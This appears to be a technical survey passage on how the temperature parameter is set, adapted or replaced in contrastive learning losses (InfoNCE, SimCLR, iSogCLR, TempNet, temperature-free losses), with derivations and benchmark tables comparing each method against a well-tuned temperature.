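Finding the best temperature by training a model at each candidate value takes a lot of compute. Researchers have therefore designed losses that set τ from the data, change it during training or replace it. Some of these losses change the similarities that training produces, while others mainly avoid the search. Distinguishing the two requires comparing each loss with the ordinary loss at a well-chosen temperature.

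*Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much that condition matters. The paper compares SimCLR with DCL, which corrects for false negatives, and HCL, which gives hard negatives extra weight. It tests each loss at SimCLR's common temperature of 0.5 and at a tuned temperature of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on STL-10, both ten-class image datasets.

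| Loss | CIFAR-10, τ = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, tuned τ | STL-10, τ = 0.5 | STL-10, tuned τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.10% | 92.19% | 81.05% | 87.91% |
| DCL | 92.00% | 92.09% | 84.26% | 88.20% |
| HCL | 92.12% | 92.10% | 87.44% | 87.46% |

At τ = 0.5, HCL beats SimCLR by 6.4 points on STL-10. At the tuned temperature, SimCLR is half a point ahead.

### InfoNCE as robust optimization

Wu and colleagues also explain what the temperature does, using distributionally robust optimization. This method trains a model on the worst distribution of data within a set distance of the observed one.

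The simplest contrastive objective for one anchor is the average similarity of its M negatives minus the similarity of its positive. The robust version replaces the equal weights 1/M with the weights q₁ to q_M that make the objective largest:

$$R = \max_{q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j s_j - s_+ \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j\log(M q_j) \le \eta$$

The sum on the right is the KL divergence between the weights and equal weights. It is 0 when all weights are equal and log M when one negative has all the weight. The budget η limits how uneven the weights can become. Because the KL divergence equals log M minus the entropy of the weights, a budget of η keeps the effective number of negatives at or above M × exp(−η).

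The temperature appears when a penalty replaces the constraint. Let τ be the penalty's multiplier, and maximize

$$\sum_j q_j s_j - \tau\Big(\sum_j q_j\log(Mq_j) - \eta\Big)$$

over all weights that sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each weight to the same constant gives q_j proportional to exp(s_j/τ). These are exactly the shares r_j that InfoNCE gives its negatives. Putting them back into the expression and choosing the multiplier that makes the result smallest gives

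$$R = \min_{\tau\ge 0}\ \Big\{\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{(s_j-s_+)/\tau}\Big) + \tau\eta\Big\}$$

The logarithm is InfoNCE without the positive in its denominator, minus the constant log M. Minimizing this form of InfoNCE at a fixed τ is therefore the same as minimizing the worst-case objective for some budget.

The budget η connects the two extremes of temperature. With η = 0, the weights stay equal and R is the linear loss that performed poorly in Wang and Liu's experiments. With η at log M or above, all the weight can go to the closest negative, and R is minus the anchor's gap. Wang and Liu's zero-temperature objective, max(s_max − s₊, 0), stays at zero once the positive is at least as similar to the anchor as the closest negative, whereas R keeps falling as the gap widens.

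R also gives every anchor equal weight in training. Its derivative is r_j for each negative and −1 for the positive, so the negatives' derivatives sum to 1 however well matched the anchor is. Ordinary InfoNCE at low temperature gives badly matched anchors far larger gradients than well-matched ones, which hurt accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with two temperatures.

### What the budget predicts about the temperature

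If the similarities of the negatives have variance V, a second-order expansion turns the expression in the braces into their average, minus s₊, plus V/(2τ) + τη. The last two terms are smallest at

$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{V}{2\eta}}$$

The best temperature is proportional to the standard deviation of the similarities and falls as the budget η grows. The approximation is exact for a very large number of normally distributed similarities, but it fails when η comes close to log M, because a few negatives then have almost all the weight.

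| Budget η | Effective share of the negatives | τ at standard deviation 0.2 | τ at standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Substituting the best τ back into the loss removes the temperature. R is then roughly the average similarity of the negatives, plus √(2η) standard deviations, minus the positive's similarity. A budget of η = 0.4 adds 0.9 standard deviations, and a budget of η = 6 adds 3.5. A lower temperature thus corresponds to requiring the positive's similarity to exceed that of a more extreme negative.

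Wu and colleagues tested the expansion by training on the average plus V/(2τ) at the tuned temperatures. This objective reached 91.81% on CIFAR-10 and 87.24% on STL-10, within 0.7 points of InfoNCE. They also found that the variance of the negatives' similarities fell as τ fell, which matches the even spread Wang and Liu measured at low temperature.

The theory is less convincing about false negatives. Wu and colleagues argue that the robust loss protects against them if the budget is large enough to include the ideal distribution, which contains only true negatives. On CIFAR-10, they used the labels to remove some or all of the false negatives, and the best τ was lower when more remained. But with ten equally common classes, removing every false negative changes the distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.11, and with 100 classes by only 0.01. Budgets this small imply high temperatures.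 The worst-case distribution also puts more weight on the most similar negatives, including the false ones, which have zero weight in the ideal distribution. Cai and colleagues found that the hardest negatives did more damage at τ = 0.07 than at 0.2, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lower τ helps when false negatives are common.

### How the budget keeps the temperature above zero

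A temperature learned with ordinary InfoNCE falls whenever positives rank first, because its gradient compares the positive's similarity with a weighted average of all candidates. In the robust loss, the derivative with respect to τ is

$$\eta - \sum_{j} r_j\log(M r_j)$$

which does not contain the positive. The temperature falls while the shares are more even than the budget allows and rises once they are less even. As τ approaches zero, the divergence approaches log M, provided one negative is closer to the anchor than all the others. If η is below log M, the derivative turns negative before τ gets to zero, and training raises τ again. Perfect ranking no longer drives the temperature down.

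The robust loss also depends on the scale of the similarities. Shrinking τ and all differences between similarities by the same factor leaves ordinary InfoNCE unchanged but multiplies the robust loss by that factor. Compressing the similarities this way raises the loss if the average R is negative, meaning that the positives' similarities exceed the worst-case average of the negatives', and lowers it if the average R is positive. The protection against compression therefore depends on the network matching most pairs well.

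The budget doesn't keep τ above zero when all negatives are equally similar to the anchor, as in a simplex, because the shares are then even at every temperature. τ also falls to zero when the budget is log M or more. A lower bound on τ prevents this in both cases. *Not All Semantics are Created Equal* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds one into the robust objective by adding a small KL penalty with a fixed multiplier τ₀. The total multiplier is then τ₀ plus the budget's multiplier, so it can't be less than τ₀. The paper sets τ₀ to 0.05 for images and 0.005 for image-text data.

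### A temperature for each item

Each anchor has its own negatives, so the robust loss has a separate best temperature for each anchor. Qiu and colleagues made these temperatures trainable in iSogCLR. A photograph of a kitten in a basket has many near neighbours in a large dataset. Its shares quickly become uneven, so its temperature has to rise to keep them within the budget. A photograph of a bridge's architectural detail has few near neighbours and gets a low temperature. The learned temperature for the bridge photograph was 0.006, just above the lower bound and below the 0.01 that CLIP learned for all items on the same data.

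The constraint should cover all negatives in the dataset, but a batch contains only a few of them. iSogCLR therefore stores a running average of each anchor's exponential sum and updates it whenever the anchor appears in a batch. The stored numbers take about 8 megabytes per million images. The running average also makes large budgets meaningful, because the divergence cannot exceed 6.2 with 511 negatives in a batch but can reach 14.9 with all 2.85 million pairs in the image-text data. Qiu and colleagues searched budgets from 0.1 to 0.4 for images and from 5.8 to 6.4 for image-text data.

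The table compares SimCLR, SogCLR and iSogCLR on image datasets, three of which have very unequal class sizes. SogCLR uses the same running averages as iSogCLR but one temperature for all items. For both SimCLR and SogCLR, the researchers chose the best temperature from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Dataset | SimCLR | SogCLR | iSogCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.74% | 88.93% | 89.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.34% | 63.14% | 63.82% |
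| ImageNet100 | 79.96% | 80.54% | 81.14% |
| CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 77.09% | 77.70% | 78.37% |
| CIFAR-100, unequal classes | 49.33% | 52.35% | 53.06% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 91.52% | 92.60% | 93.08% |

Separate temperatures add 0.3 to 0.7 points over SogCLR. The largest gain over SimCLR, 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 with classes of unequal size, comes mostly from features SogCLR already has.

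iSogCLR replaces the search for τ with a search for the budget. The starting temperature hardly matters: values from 0.1 to 0.7 changed its ImageNet100 accuracy by 0.3 points, while the same range of fixed temperatures changed SimCLR's by 1.3. But the budget matters about as much as the separate temperatures do. In a test that varied only the budget, the worst choice from 0.1 to 0.4 put iSogCLR below SogCLR on four of the six datasets.

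The learned temperatures seem to change how the embeddings are arranged. On CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes, rare classes were overrepresented among the 600 images with the lowest temperatures. Most images with high temperatures lay near the centres of clusters, while most with low temperatures lay outside the clusters. This agrees with Kukleva and colleagues' argument that common items benefit from a high τ and rare ones from a low τ. However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional projections of the embeddings, which can distort distances, and there are no measurements of uniformity or tolerance to confirm it.

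Qiu and colleagues also tried giving each item its own temperature in ordinary InfoNCE, without a budget. The average temperature kept growing from its initial value of 0.01, and training hardly converged. They argue that a higher temperature lowers the loss of a well-matched pair, but the formula implies that it raises the loss. Misranked anchors more likely caused the growth, because at τ = 0.01 their gradients push τ up strongly, while those of well-matched anchors are almost zero.

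### Predicting temperatures with a network

Stored temperatures are tied to particular training items, so they can't be used for new data. They can also overfit when a caption is wrong. *To Cool or not to Cool?* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with TempNet, a small network that computes a temperature from an item's embedding.

TempNet's design follows from the condition that the shares use exactly the budget. Solving it for τ gives

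$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\sum_j r_j s_j - \tau\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}\Big)$$

The equation has τ on both sides and requires the similarities to all negatives. TempNet approximates it by comparing the embedding with 256 learned reference vectors and combining the results in a similar formula. A final layer maps the output to a fixed range, 0.001 to 0.05 for image-text data. The network has about 130,000 parameters, and its gradients do not flow back into the embeddings.

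The models in the next table all trained on about 2.85 million captioned web images with batches of 512. CLIP learned a single temperature, and SogCLR used a tuned temperature of 0.01. The retrieval columns give the share of searches that ranked the correct match first on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Method | Finding the caption | Finding the photograph | ImageNet zero-shot | CIFAR-10 zero-shot |
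|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.9% | 41.0% | 36.3% | 60.6% |
| SogCLR | 57.2% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 61.1% |
| iSogCLR | 60.2% | 44.4% | 40.7% | 58.9% |
| TempNet | 62.5% | 46.2% | 42.3% | 61.8% |

Temperatures matter more in image-text training than they did for images alone. iSogCLR beats SogCLR by 3 points on caption retrieval and on ImageNet, though it loses 2 points on CIFAR-10. TempNet improves on iSogCLR in every column. SogCLR and CLIP both use a single temperature near 0.01, so SogCLR's lead over CLIP has another source, probably its running averages and the equal total push it gives every anchor.

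TempNet's temperatures also carry over to new data. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained TempNet alongside a frozen CLIP model on 12 million image-text pairs, then used the temperatures it predicted to train a new model on a smaller dataset. That model found more correct matches on MS COCO than models trained with iSogCLR or SogCLR.

TempNet still requires tuning. The researchers searched budgets from 7 to 10 and several learning rates, and kept settings whose average temperature ended between 0.01 and 0.02, the range common in earlier work. The method therefore varies temperatures around an already established level.

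### Schedules and slow cooling

A simpler approach changes one temperature for all items over time. In 2023, Kukleva and colleagues let τ follow a cosine wave during training:

$$\tau(t) = \tau_{\min} + (\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min})\,\frac{1+\cos(2\pi t/T)}{2}$$

The schedule alternates between temperatures that suit common items and temperatures that suit rare items, but it still requires choosing two temperatures and a period T. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* raises the same objection to most adaptive methods, which often have more settings to tune than a fixed τ.

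*Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) asks how fast τ could fall without trapping training in a poor arrangement. It borrows from simulated annealing, an optimization method that adds random noise and slowly reduces it. In the paper's model, the embeddings follow the gradient while noise of size √(2τ) shakes them. The temperature therefore controls both the sharpness of the softmax and the strength of the noise. The inverse temperature rises as

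$$\beta(t) = c\,\log(t+K)$$

If c is at most 1/ΔE, where ΔE is the highest barrier between a poor arrangement and a better one, the embeddings approach a global minimum with probability tending to 1. With a larger c, they can stay in a poor arrangement forever. The paper also bounds the probability of failure after a finite time t, which falls like a power of t at the critical rate and faster than any power with slower cooling.

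This result gives little information about the similarities a network ends up with. It concerns the minima of the loss multiplied by τ, in the limit of zero temperature. In that limit, the scaled loss is Wang and Liu's triplet loss with margin zero, whose minima include collapsed embeddings and ones with very narrow gaps. The paper's proof describes a final state spread uniformly over the minima, which does not favor wide gaps.

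The schedule is also too slow to use. If β reaches 10 (τ = 0.1) after 1,000 steps, reaching τ = 0.01 on the same schedule takes about 10³⁰ steps. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute the barrier height for a deep network and that much faster cosine schedules work in practice. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the random choice of batches and does not shrink with √τ. The theorem gives a reason to lower τ gradually, but it does not provide a temperature or rate to use in practice.

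### Replacing the temperature with a curve

All the methods above divide similarities by a number. Another family applies a nonlinear function to the similarity before the softmax. The function's local temperature at a given similarity is 1 divided by its slope there, and it acts as τ for small differences around that similarity.

*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) replaces s/τ with the log-odds of the rescaled similarity:

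$$\log\frac{1+s}{1-s} = 2\,\text{arctanh}(s)$$

This score runs from minus infinity to infinity, so a positive can always gain more softmax weight by moving closer to its anchor. The paper presents this as the remedy for gradients that vanish at low τ and persist at high τ. But the formula still contains a local temperature, (1 − s²)/2, which is 0.5 for perpendicular embeddings and falls toward zero as the similarity approaches 1. The factor of 2 in the score sets the value for perpendicular embeddings, just as τ = 0.5 would.

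The paper tried four fixed temperatures (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) on three tasks.

| Task | Best fixed τ | Score at best fixed τ | Temperature-free loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image classes, nearest neighbours | 0.25 | 84.43% | 84.65% |
| Classifying papers in a citation network | 0.5 | 67.33 | 67.95 |
| Anomaly detection | 0.25 | 97.22 | 97.28 |

For images, the gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and for the citation network it is much smaller than that. On a language task and a recommendation task, the paper compared the new loss only with the temperatures reported in earlier work, 0.05 and 0.8, and again found slight gains. The loss therefore removes the need to search for a temperature on these tasks, but it doesn't clearly beat a well-tuned one. The best fixed values in the table are also close to the 0.5 in the formula.

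In principle, the new loss changes the structure of the similarities, because its log-odds score depends on their absolute values, while ordinary InfoNCE depends only on the differences between them. If all M negatives are perpendicular to the anchor, the positive gets half the softmax weight when its similarity is (M − 1)/(M + 1). That is 0.992 for 255 negatives and 0.99994 for the 32,767 in a CLIP batch. Two crops of one photograph might be that similar, but a photograph and a short caption rarely could be. The loss could therefore behave very differently on image-text data. The paper did not test such data, and it did not measure how the similarities changed on the tasks it did test.

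### Steeper or flatter near the top

Erol and colleagues' 2026 correction to the softmax comes from extreme-value theory (the statistics of largest values) and compares negatives near similarity 1 by their distance from 1. If only the ratio of two such distances matters, a candidate with similarity s must have a weight proportional to 1/(1 − s)^a for some number a, and the local temperature is (1 − s)/a. For similarities close to 1, the log-odds score follows the same rule with a = 1.

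*TeMo*, from September 2026, changes the scores in the opposite direction by setting τ separately for each pair and raising it for similar pairs. If, for example, τ rises linearly from 0.05 at similarity 0 to 0.1 at similarity 1, and gradients flow through it, the slope of s/τ falls faster than 1/τ as similarity rises.

| Similarity | Local temperature, log-odds score | Local temperature, distance rule with a = 1 | Local temperature, τ rising from 0.05 to 0.1 |
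|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The first two rules concentrate the push on the closest negatives, and the third spreads it out. Which is better should depend on the starting temperature. At τ = 0.5, ordinary InfoNCE pushes almost evenly on the most similar negatives, so concentrating the push can help. At 0.01 or 0.05, it already pushes mainly on the closest ones, some of which are false negatives, so spreading the push out can help. Either change could partly be making up for a badly chosen τ.

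Erol and colleagues' image experiments, all at τ = 0.5, cannot rule this out. Their correction gained up to 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.6 on STL-10. In Wu and colleagues' tests, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2 improved SimCLR by 6.9 points on STL-10. On CIFAR-100, lowering it to 0.3 gained 2.3 points in Wang and Liu's sweep but 0.3 in the experiments behind iSogCLR. The correction may still be better than any single temperature, but showing that requires a baseline at 0.2 or 0.3.

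For TeMo, the equivalent baseline is a fixed temperature near the average of its pair temperatures. These averages settle at stable values during training, whereas a learned τ falls until it hits a bound. This stability doesn't by itself show that the level is a good one, because when the temperature depends on a pair's similarity, its average settles once the similarities do. Raising τ only for similar pairs also compresses the upper end of the scores, so the network has to separate close pairs further to gain the same softmax weight. Measuring how far apart these pairs end up would show whether the similarity structure has changed.

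Wu and colleagues compared a milder version of the same idea with a tuned temperature. They considered the worst-case weights too extreme, so their loss, ADNCE, multiplies each negative's exponential by a bell curve centred on a chosen similarity μ. With the default width of 1, this changes the local inverse temperature at similarity s from 1/τ to 1/τ + μ − s. At τ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, the local temperature rises only from 0.26 at similarity 0 to 0.35 at similarity 1. On seven sentence-similarity datasets, ADNCE raised the average rank correlation with human ratings (×100) from 76.8 at the tuned τ to 77.0 with one language model and 77.1 with another. ADNCE also requires tuning μ.
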